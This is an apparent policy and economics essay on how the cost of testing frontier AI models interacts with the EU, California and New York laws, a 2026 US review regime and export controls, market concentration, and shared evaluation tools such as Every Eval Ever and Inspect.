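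The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 aligning it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act uses the same two thresholds and exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

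| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main testing duty | Run state-of-the-art evaluations | Publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risk; summarise the results | Same as California |
| Smaller developers above the training threshold | Same tests, simpler reports | Basic facts and incident reports | Basic facts and incident reports |

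The firm with $20 million in revenue therefore has no duty to test under either state law, whatever models it trains. If complying with those laws cost a large developer $2 million, the smallest developer covered would spend 0.4% of its revenue. That is 40 times the share that the firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend, but it would hardly determine which companies survive.

New York's fee could take a larger share of revenue from the smaller of the large developers, because the act requires them to pay "pro rata" without specifying how to divide the bill. If the regulator spent $10 million a year and split the bill equally among ten developers, each would pay $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. If the regulator split the bill by revenue, both would pay the same percentage. The regulator can also add reporting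 requirements, which could raise costs later.

The state laws may not last in their current form. Baker Botts' *March 2026* (2026) explains that a federal executive order of December 2025 directs agencies to take steps that could lead to court challenges to state AI laws, although the order itself doesn't override them.

A small firm that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and sells it in the EU has the same duty to test it as a large firm, so the argument about fixed costs is strongest in this case.

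### Is testing cheap compared with training?

Supporters of mandatory testing reply that anyone who can afford to train such a model can afford to test it. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the cost of a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations at about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million Google spent training Gemini. Wilson concluded that training costs concentrate the market and that testing costs are too small to do so.

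Wilson, who worked for the Center for AI Policy and was arguing for mandatory testing, called the figures back-of-the-napkin maths. The figures also predate today's long agent evaluations. The most expensive security test described earlier would cost $426,000 per model by itself.

A rough estimate for the EU's code is higher. Suppose a team of five works on each of the four named risks for 20 business days, at $1,000 per person per day. That costs $400,000, and outside evaluators doing the same work cost another $400,000. If both groups also run the expensive security test, the total is about $1.65 million. Lowering the cap to 50 million tokens per attempt reduces the total to about $800,000. Neither figure includes writing new tests or using the model to study the other three risks, so $2 million is a plausible cost for a thorough assessment.

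The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The formula used earlier for OpenAI and the Chinese developers gives a similar figure of about $22.5 million for 10²⁵ operations, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations would cost ten times as much.

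| | Model at the EU's threshold | Model at the states' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $22.5 million | $225 million |
| Wilson's $235,000 as a share | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| $2 million as a share | 8.9% | 0.9% |

Testing is clearly cheap compared with training at the states' threshold. At the EU's threshold, 8.9% is a noticeable expense, though $2 million is less than 1% of what Z.ai spent on research compute in a year.

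The table also shows why the comparison with revenue can mislead. A firm with $20 million in revenue that trains a model at the EU's threshold spends $22.5 million, more than a year's revenue, on the final run alone. Investors must be funding it, and they will probably care more about that expense than about the $2 million.

### Costs that the leaders can spread

Some EU rules let an established developer test once and reuse the result. Under the code, a developer can skip outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code came out. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model well, and is presumed to if it built that model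 itself.

Letting one assessment cover several models helps a company that releases a large model and then several smaller ones. If an assessment costs $2 million and covers four models, the average cost is $500,000 per model. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own to rely on. It could rely on another developer's open-weight model, but only if it had all the information needed for a full assessment, and the weights alone may not be enough.

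Testing by the leading developers may also raise the standard for everyone else. The law requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and the code includes test-time compute among the things testers should adjust. If the leading developers allow 500 million tokens per attempt where 50 million used to be normal, a regulator could reasonably ask why a smaller firm stopped at 50 million. Compliance would then cost more each year even if the law stayed the same.

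Other parts of the code have the opposite effect. A model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model is exempt from the code's security measures, so developers behind the leaders avoid an expense that the leaders must pay. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, unless a model counts as similarly safe. This might help university groups, even if it doesn't help start-ups.

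### When the thresholds reach smaller firms

A threshold set in arithmetic operations covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or let developers contest their status quickly. The law requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ in late July 2026.

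If the price of computing fell by an assumed 30% a year, training a model at the EU's threshold would cost $7.7 million after three years instead of $22.5 million. If the required testing still cost $2 million, it would rise from 8.9% to 26% of the cost of training. Any given test should also cost less to run, but specialists' pay probably won't fall, and the state of the art may require bigger tests.

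In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that training-compute thresholds can cover too much and too little at once. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, yet it probably took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. It is also hard to decide which operations count, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate training data. Developers then have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and regulators have a reason to audit them, which raises costs for everyone.

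Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing. California and New York moved partway towards this by adding a revenue test. As training gets cheaper, more firms will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but those with less than $500 million in revenue will still have only the lighter duties. But the revenue test also treats a start-up with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales as small, while a spending test would cover it.

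Customers may demand tests that the law doesn't. A bank that receives a detailed risk report from OpenAI might well ask a start-up for the same thing before signing a contract. If ten banks each wanted their own $100,000 test, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on testing, or 0.5% if they all accepted one report. Such demands are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are. Without that evidence, they are a weak reason to blame the laws for these costs, which small developers might face anyway.

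### The US review of new models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security. According to Senator Ted Budd's letter to the White House (2026), the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The review lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

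The order describes the process as voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market, Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The government used export controls, which usually limit sales of sensitive technology to other countries. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

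An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls export-control law a "strained fit" for this purpose. The government can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department had previously said that potential access doesn't count. Commerce could in principle have added the models themselves to its list of controlled items, but the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

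OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal way to release a model.

### Is it a licensing system?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in practice set up an involuntary approval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only". The two think tanks usually disagree about regulation, so their agreement is some evidence for the claim.

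An article in Just Security argues that the order creates no licence, and that the president couldn't have created one without relying on an existing law or getting Congress to pass a new one. If the administration tried anyway, the article argues, the courts would quickly stop it.

Both sides can be right because they describe different things. Anthropic lost its models through export controls, which are separate from the order. Once Commerce showed it would use those controls, OpenAI had a good reason to accept a "voluntary" request. A developer of a leading model would now be unwise to release it without asking first, even though no law requires this.

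An ordinary licensing system has published criteria and usually a way to appeal. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the export-control letter to Anthropic as "standardless" and based on contested technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government decided after the release and gave no consistent reason.

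### Do secret rules favour companies close to the government?

The administration finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner found it unclear which models it covered. The big companies have read it, but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish it.

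Knowing the threshold lets a company test its model against similar tasks, plan for the review and set a release date. Without that knowledge, it has to guess whether the rules apply. Security clearances are another obstacle, because most employees of AI developers don't have them, according to an objection in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A large company can afford to hire people who do, and to keep lawyers and former officials in Washington.

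Delay is also harder on a small company. A start-up that spends $50 million a year and has no other product uses up about $4 million during a 30-day review, twice the assumed cost of the tests. A large developer can keep selling its older models. A late objection could be even worse for a company that releases open weights, because the company can't recall a model people have already downloaded.

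The only companies known to have had models blocked or restricted in June were Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. While Anthropic's best models were off the market for 19 days, its rivals had a chance to win customers. RANE warns that such limits could help Chinese developers. Smaller American developers might also benefit, and many of their models may be too weak to need a review.

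Anthropic's case suggests that good relations with the government matter more than size. Transformer links the action to a long feud over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models, though this is an interpretation and the government cited security. Still, unpublished criteria make favouritism easier to practise and harder to disprove. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a broader pattern of interventions aimed at particular companies without clear rules.

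The largest companies also have more chance to influence future requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump in September and signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. If Congress later makes those audits compulsory, the six companies will already have procedures in place, and smaller developers will have to meet a standard they had no part in negotiating.

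## Does testing at scale concentrate capability and market power?

A developer that tests more cheaply than its rivals still has to turn those tests into better models or more customers faster than the rivals can copy it. Economists who study the AI market have mostly studied other causes of concentration, chiefly the cost of training.

### Fixed costs, tipping and vertical integration

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) into three parts. Training the model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a field such as medicine is a smaller one, and running it for customers costs relatively little. One model can serve many industries, so there are economies of scope as well as scale. They don't list testing separately, but it belongs mostly to the two fixed costs, because a developer tests a model while training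 and adapting it.

High fixed costs limit how many developers a market can support. Suppose that customers spend R a year, that a fraction m of this remains after the cost of running the models, and that each developer must spend F a year to stay at the frontier. If the developers share the market equally, the number that can break even is

n = m × R / F

With R at $100 billion, m at one half and F at $10 billion, the market supports five developers. If F triples and nothing else changes, it supports only one. If R also grows 5.4-fold, it supports nine.

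In 2024 Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or revenue would grow faster. They cited an estimate that spending on computing for leading AI systems had roughly tripled every year. *2026* (2026), an annual report on business use of AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that business spending on deployed AI grew 5.4-fold in a year, to $177 billion. If both rates held, revenue grew faster than costs, and the market had room for more developers in 2026 than in 2025. But by Menlo's figures the market became more concentrated, so rising fixed costs explain at most part of the concentration.

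Korinek and Vipra also worry that the market could tip, meaning that one or a few firms pull so far ahead that the others give up. Digital platforms tipped because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, data from users, and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are weak for chatbots, since one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. But an AI developer with better internal models can build the next model faster. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and digital platforms had no equivalent.

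Testing matters for two of these forces. A/B test results and usage records are part of the data that users supply, and development experiments are part of the work that better models speed up. Testing has little to do with users' reluctance to switch, which comes from habit and the extra expense of subscribing to a second chatbot.

The other main concern is vertical integration. A company that owns chips, cloud services or popular office software could deny them to rivals. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. But integration can also lower prices for customers by removing one company's profit margin.

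Developers increasingly compete with the companies that buy their models. Menlo Ventures estimates that the leading developers' coding agents were bringing in $24 billion a year by September 2026, up from $1 billion, while everyone else's coding products grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The developers' share of the coding market rose from about 22% to 71%. A developer with its own coding tool can run A/B tests on it, learn from users' sessions and supply the model at cost. The figures don't show how much each of these helped, and some customers may have preferred the developers' tools.

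### How testing could feed a lead

A better model attracts more users. The revenue they bring in pays for more experiments, and their usage data shows developers what to fix, so the next model improves too. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, which summarizes a paper Korinek and Vipra wrote for the institute, calls the data part of this process "a virtuous cycle for incumbents". Computing power for research also helps developers hire. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for ambitious work, and that newcomers often have to pay a premium to lure them away.

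Whether this leads to dominance depends on how fast rivals catch up. A simple model of the gap between a leader and a follower is

next year's gap = (1 + g − c) × this year's gap

Here g is the percentage by which feedback from the leader's extra users and revenue widens the gap each year, and c is the percentage by which the follower narrows it through its own work and by copying. The market tips only if g stays above c. Suppose the leader is 12 points ahead on a benchmark and c is 50%. If g is 20%, the gap falls to 8.4 points after one year and 5.9 after two. If g is 60%, it grows to 13.2 points after one year and 14.5 after two.

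Nobody has measured g for AI developers. The Bing experiments suggest that revenue matters more than extra users, because revenue pays for testing more ideas. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Korinek and Vipra cite, argues on theoretical grounds that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough.

### What would show that testing is a cause?

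Leading developers also have more chips, talent and capital, and some have better distribution. Testing would stand out as a separate cause of their lead if it made up a large share of their costs, if rivals had failed because they lacked it, or if the leaders' advantage grew with the number of tests they ran.

Testing's share of costs depends on what one counts. Running the eight-repeat version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard every week would cost $16.6 million a year, about 0.1% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Evaluations would have to be many times more extensive for their cost to keep out a well-funded rival.

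Development experiments are far more expensive, and account for part of the $4.5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research compute outside its final training runs in 2024. Developers use chips partly to run these experiments, so chips and experiments are not really competing explanations. Isolating the effect of experiments would require comparing developers that had similar chips, staff and money but ran different numbers of experiments, and nobody has published such a comparison.

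The best-known failures seem to have been caused more by a lack of money than by too little testing. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google DeepMind made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising investment needed for leading models played an important part. Experiments were probably among the things these start-ups couldn't afford, but there is no documented case of a developer with enough chips and staff that failed because it tested too little. Outsiders would find such a case hard to recognise, because the developer would look like any other company with a disappointing product.

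xAI is a clear example of successful entry. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and a model it had released by August 2024 placed it third among developers on Chatbot Arena that November. It began with no chatbot users on whom to run A/B tests, though it had a great deal of money and close ties to Musk's social network, X.

Frontier developers don't publish how many tests they run, so users and computing power have to serve as rough substitutes when judging whether a lead grows with testing. Neither has predicted success among business customers. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had half of the business market and the most popular chatbot, which gave it the most users for A/B tests. By mid-2025 its share had halved to 25% and Anthropic had overtaken it with 32%, according to Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*. Google DeepMind probably had more computing power than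 Anthropic in December 2025, yet Google's share of business spending fell sharply over the following year. This evidence is inconclusive because it covers only a few companies, and two developers with the same computing power may run very different experiments. But if the number of tests determined market share, OpenAI's early lead should have lasted longer.

Computing power could still concentrate the market in future. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Those two were growing faster than the rest of the industry. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. Revenue would fund this growth, regardless of how many of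 the chips were used for testing.

### Market shares in late 2026

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for a market split equally among ten firms. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Most businesses buy access to models through an API, an interface that lets their own software call the model. Menlo Ventures estimates that in September 2026 Anthropic received 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their contribution to the index is

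55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% adds at most 25 points, if one firm holds all of it. An index of 4,067 corresponds to a market of about two and a half equal-sized firms (10,000/4,067). A year earlier, the top three firms had shares of 40%, 27% and 21%, which contributed 2,770 points, and the market was equivalent to about three and a half equal-sized firms.

Among consumers, ChatGPT is further ahead. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions Across Six* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10%. At 81%, ChatGPT alone contributes 6,561 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. But the result depends heavily on what one counts. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reports that a different measure put ChatGPT below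 half in June, with Gemini gaining.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds the opposite trend to Menlo's. Du's concentration index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, but that label relies on an older threshold of 2,500. The three datasets Du describes cover prices and model characteristics, not market shares, so the source of the shares is hard to check.

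| Market | Date | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | 2,770–2,914 |
| Business spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067–4,092 |
| Sessions on six chatbots (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | about 6,630–6,740 |
| Model services (Du) | Early 2026 | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 |

Menlo's report found Anthropic in the lead, but Menlo invests in Anthropic, which is a reason for caution. The report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news article about the findings. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, describes an earlier survey in which OpenAI led with about 56% of spending. a16z invests in OpenAI and surveyed only 100 executives,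 all from large companies, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out.

Revenue figures support Menlo's ranking. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion at an annual rate, a little over half of it from businesses. Anthropic's annual rate had reportedly approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. By all of these estimates, a few developers take most of the market's revenue.

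### Prices, entry and switching

A high concentration index doesn't prove market power. Customers may have chosen the same supplier because it is the best, and may leave as soon as it isn't. Prices, entry by new suppliers and customer switching are better evidence of whether customers can leave.

Closed models cost businesses about $0.70 per million tokens on average and open-weight models $0.13, according to 岳. Open-weight models handle 19% of the tokens but receive 4% of the spending. Customers may pay five times as much for closed models because the sellers have market power or because the models are worth it. A better model that saves a $100-an-hour engineer ten minutes is worth about $17 in time, which covers the price difference on 29 million tokens.

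Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, though individual prices vary widely around both trends. The most expensive models show no clear trend. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost. That is plausible, but DeepSeek may also have had lower costs. Its entry did not end high prices at the top of the market, since a few months later reasoning models in Du's data again sold for 23 times as much as others.

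More recent evidence comes from Ramp, a company that handles payments for US businesses. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist, reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Some of that fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models.

Anthropic evidently has some power over its prices. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that the company takes a hard line on discounts once business customers have used up the tokens they bought. According to the same article, this has given OpenAI an opening to offer more flexible terms, and such competition limits market power.

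Businesses can use that opening because many already have accounts with both companies. In October 2026, Kharazian reports, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. The two groups overlap by at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6

percentage points, so at least half of the businesses that pay for AI pay both. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), a French report on earlier Ramp data, describes firms moving easily between developers according to performance, price and rules about data. Ramp's customers aren't typical of all businesses, however. Kharazian also notes that 1% of firms supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of these are technology, finance and technical companies backed by venture capital. They have the staff to compare models and switch, which smaller customers may lack.

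Consumers may be sticking with AI products for longer. The share of new claude.ai users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). This could be because people find it harder to leave or because Claude has improved.

New entrants can still win customers, but they need a great deal of capital. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses were customers of SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian attributes SpaceXAI's growth to its coding product, a popular consumer agent and an "immense compute advantage", and expects a three-way race that pushes prices down. A company with that much computing power can also run most of the tests its rivals do. Its success shows that very rich firms can enter the market, but is weak evidence that a smaller developer could.

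### Followers and imitators

Open-weight models are the main limit on how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within about a year on several benchmarks. AISI's estimate of how far larger open models lag the closed frontier on security tasks had shrunk to between four and seven months by July 2026. In the earlier formula, c seems to have matched or exceeded g.

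A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports the results of tests that AISI and its American counterpart ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control gained through 41 flaws in browser software | 0 | 20 on average |
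| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from those models. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on the browser test, while the best closed models did so about half the time. An open model that scores well on easier tasks would not replace a closed one for somebody who needs that ability.

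This may be why open models follow closely but earn little. Kharazian finds that Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models took 69.5% of AI spending by Ramp's customers in October. If most of the money goes to the newest models, a developer that is always four months ahead can keep most of the revenue without increasing its lead. Followers do well mainly in the cheaper part of the market. Moonshot's Kimi models receive 61% of US business spending on open models, but that is only about 2.4% of all business spending on models.

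Followers can also learn from a leader's outputs. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. At Anthropic's November price of $40 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. The answers reflect the experiments that went into the stronger model, so the follower gets part of the benefit of those experiments without running them. But the follower doesn't learn which ideas failed. Leading developers also forbid distillation in their terms of service and try to block it. It is unknown how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation.

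Product features are even easier to copy because anyone can see them. A rival could copy any visible changes among Airbnb's 20 or so successful ones without repeating the other 230 experiments, though it might not know which had helped or whether they would help on its own site. Research findings used to spread similarly, through publication. Korinek and Vipra note that developers shared their model designs fairly freely until ChatGPT's release but have since become more secretive, which makes catching up harder.

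### Who decides what to measure?

A developer can also gain influence by creating the tests that others use. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) compares who makes models with who makes influential benchmarks.

By early 2025, model development had spread across many organisations. Among 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025, the most prolific producer accounted for about 17%, and more than a hundred smaller organisations made nearly half. In 2023 alone, 95 organisations released their first model. These figures count every model equally, so a small university model counts as much as GPT-4.

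To measure influence over benchmarks, Cebrian and colleagues gave each benchmark a score based on its citations, c, and the number of users who had marked it as a favourite on the software site GitHub, s:

a = ln(1 + c) + 0.25 × ln(1 + s)

Cebrian and colleagues then divided each benchmark's score equally among the institutions behind it. A benchmark with 1,000 citations and 2,000 favourites scores about 8.8, so two institutions that made it together would get 4.4 each. The top institution held about 31% of all influence, and the top three held nearly half. The paper reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means every institution has an equal share and a value close to 1 means one institution has nearly everything.

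The 31% figure is doubtful. Elsewhere the paper gives the institutions an HHI of 0.042, on a scale where a monopoly scores 1, but a single institution with a 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself. If the HHI is right, no institution could hold more than about 20%, which isn't far above the leading model-maker's 17%. A table of robustness checks also starts from a Gini of 0.675 instead of 0.89. Cebrian and colleagues had a model infer each author's employer and did not then merge different names for the same institution. Influence over benchmarks probably is concentrated, but the contrast with model-making may be weaker than in the headline figures.

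It is also unclear whether concentration is increasing. The estimates suggest it was falling by about 14% a year for benchmarks and 28% for models, but neither trend is statistically significant.

Google, Microsoft and Stanford University had the most connections in the benchmark network, followed by two more American universities, with OpenAI tenth. The influence therefore belongs partly to universities, and it hasn't translated directly into sales, as Google's share of business spending has fallen. The study also covers only public benchmarks, so it leaves out the private tests that leading developers rely on, such as Anthropic's audit scenarios.

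A popular benchmark can still help its creator, because other developers tune their models to the abilities it tests. It also gives everyone else a common test they don't have to build. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, a steady supply of new benchmarks reduced concentration much more than penalties for overused ones did. The simulation assumes that popular benchmarks attract more users, so it can suggest how concentration might arise but can't confirm that it arose that way.

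### Restricted releases

A company can also concentrate capability by deciding who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company had reported that the model could on its own find critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Restricting access may well have been prudent, but it also gave the selected organisations an ability their competitors couldn't buy.

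Before Mythos, OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra say put them ahead of their competitors. A few months of early access to a writing assistant may matter little, but early access to a model that finds security flaws could matter more, because the organisations that have it can repair their systems before others know about the flaws.

Restricted releases also slow down followers, who can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. They make the followers' lag look shorter than it is, too. If a developer uses a model internally or with partners for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it six months after release, the real lag is nine months. During those first three months, the developer can use the model to speed up its research, which is the feedback loop that worries Korinek and Vipra.

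Security test results can justify restricting access to a model, but this doesn't depend on economies of scale, because one convincing evaluation could be enough. The advantage comes from the decision to restrict access, which a developer with a small testing budget could also make about a dangerous model.

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. The export controls that took Anthropic's two leading models off the market in June 2026 covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as people abroad, and Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users quickly enough. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. They also report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. A bank in Norway would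 have more choice on price with ten competing American developers than with two, but a single US government decision could still cut it off from all ten.

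## What could spread testing capacity more widely?

Any number of people can use a published test result without using it up. If it is also hard to exclude people who haven't paid, economists call it a public good. Private buyers tend to fund too little of a public good, because each payer gets only part of the benefit. *Every Eval Ever* applies this argument to shared evaluation tools, which everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone.

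Suppose a test costs $40,000, about what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost, and the result is worth $15,000 to each of four organisations. The test is worth running, because the result is worth $60,000 in total, but none of the four will pay for it alone. If the result were worth $50,000 to each, any of them would gain by paying, but each would gain more by waiting for another to pay. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its results secret, which protects its lead but leaves outsiders to pay for the same test again.

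### Four organisations and one test

Hugging Face describes how different groups end up paying for overlapping tests. A frontier developer pays for a large set of agent tests, a university group pays to repeat some of them, an auditor pays to test the models it cares about, and a journalist pays to spot-check the leaderboard. If all four ran the full $40,000 test separately, they would spend $160,000. Running it once and splitting the bill would cost each of them $10,000 and save $120,000 in total.

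In practice their needs overlap only partly. If half of each organisation's test is common to all four, together they pay $20,000 for the common half, and each pays $20,000 for the rest. The total is $100,000, and the saving falls to $60,000.

They could also spend the full $160,000 on four runs of the same test and share the results. Averaging four independent runs halves the random error, which may be worth more than saving the money, given how noisy a single run is.

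Sharing a test suite spreads only the fixed cost of building it, while sharing results also spreads the cost of running it, which is most of the total for long agent tests.

By May 2026, the *Every Eval Ever* database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. Volunteers had converted these results from 31 formats into one. Its contributors estimate that rerunning the tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, with a middle estimate of $221,000. They assume 1,000 short questions per test and leave out the extra cost of agent runs, so the middle estimate comes to 96 cents per result. Sharing more results from expensive tests like PaperBench would save much more.

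Shared results are only useful if readers know how the tester got them. Two groups reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on the MMLU exam because they used different testing software. In 98% of the database's entries, the source doesn't identify the service that ran the model. The database lists conflicting results side by side, and users have to decide which to trust.

Records of each answer are more valuable than a total score. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models question by question, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. If each model's scores have standard deviation σ and the two models' scores have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference over N questions is

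√(2σ²(1 − ρ)/N)

When ρ is 0.5, a tester needs half as many questions as when the scores are unrelated. If the older model's answers are already public, the tester needs to run only the new model. Together these savings cut the cost to a quarter, provided that both models were tested with the same settings.

### Open testing software

AISI pays to develop Inspect and maintain the test collection built on it, and the charity Open Philanthropy has paid to coordinate the volunteers. Free software reduces the fixed cost of testing but doesn't make the model's tokens cheaper.

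When volunteers add a test and their scores differ from the published ones by more than 5%, they look for the reason. These differences are fairly common because researchers leave out details such as the exact model version.

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can spread its errors and lead everyone to measure the same things. Such errors can be serious. In the original version of τ-bench, the customer service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, according to Hugging Face. Everyone who reuses a test with such a fault gets misleading scores, which may look more reliable because they agree.

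### Secret tests and second opinions

Some tests have to stay private so that models can't memorise the answers in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

and nobody looking at the score alone could tell that eight of those points are false. Publishing a full record of a test makes this more likely. Many test makers don't guard against it well. A review of 17 agent benchmarks that Hugging Face cites found that 12 lacked a suitable set of held-back tasks.

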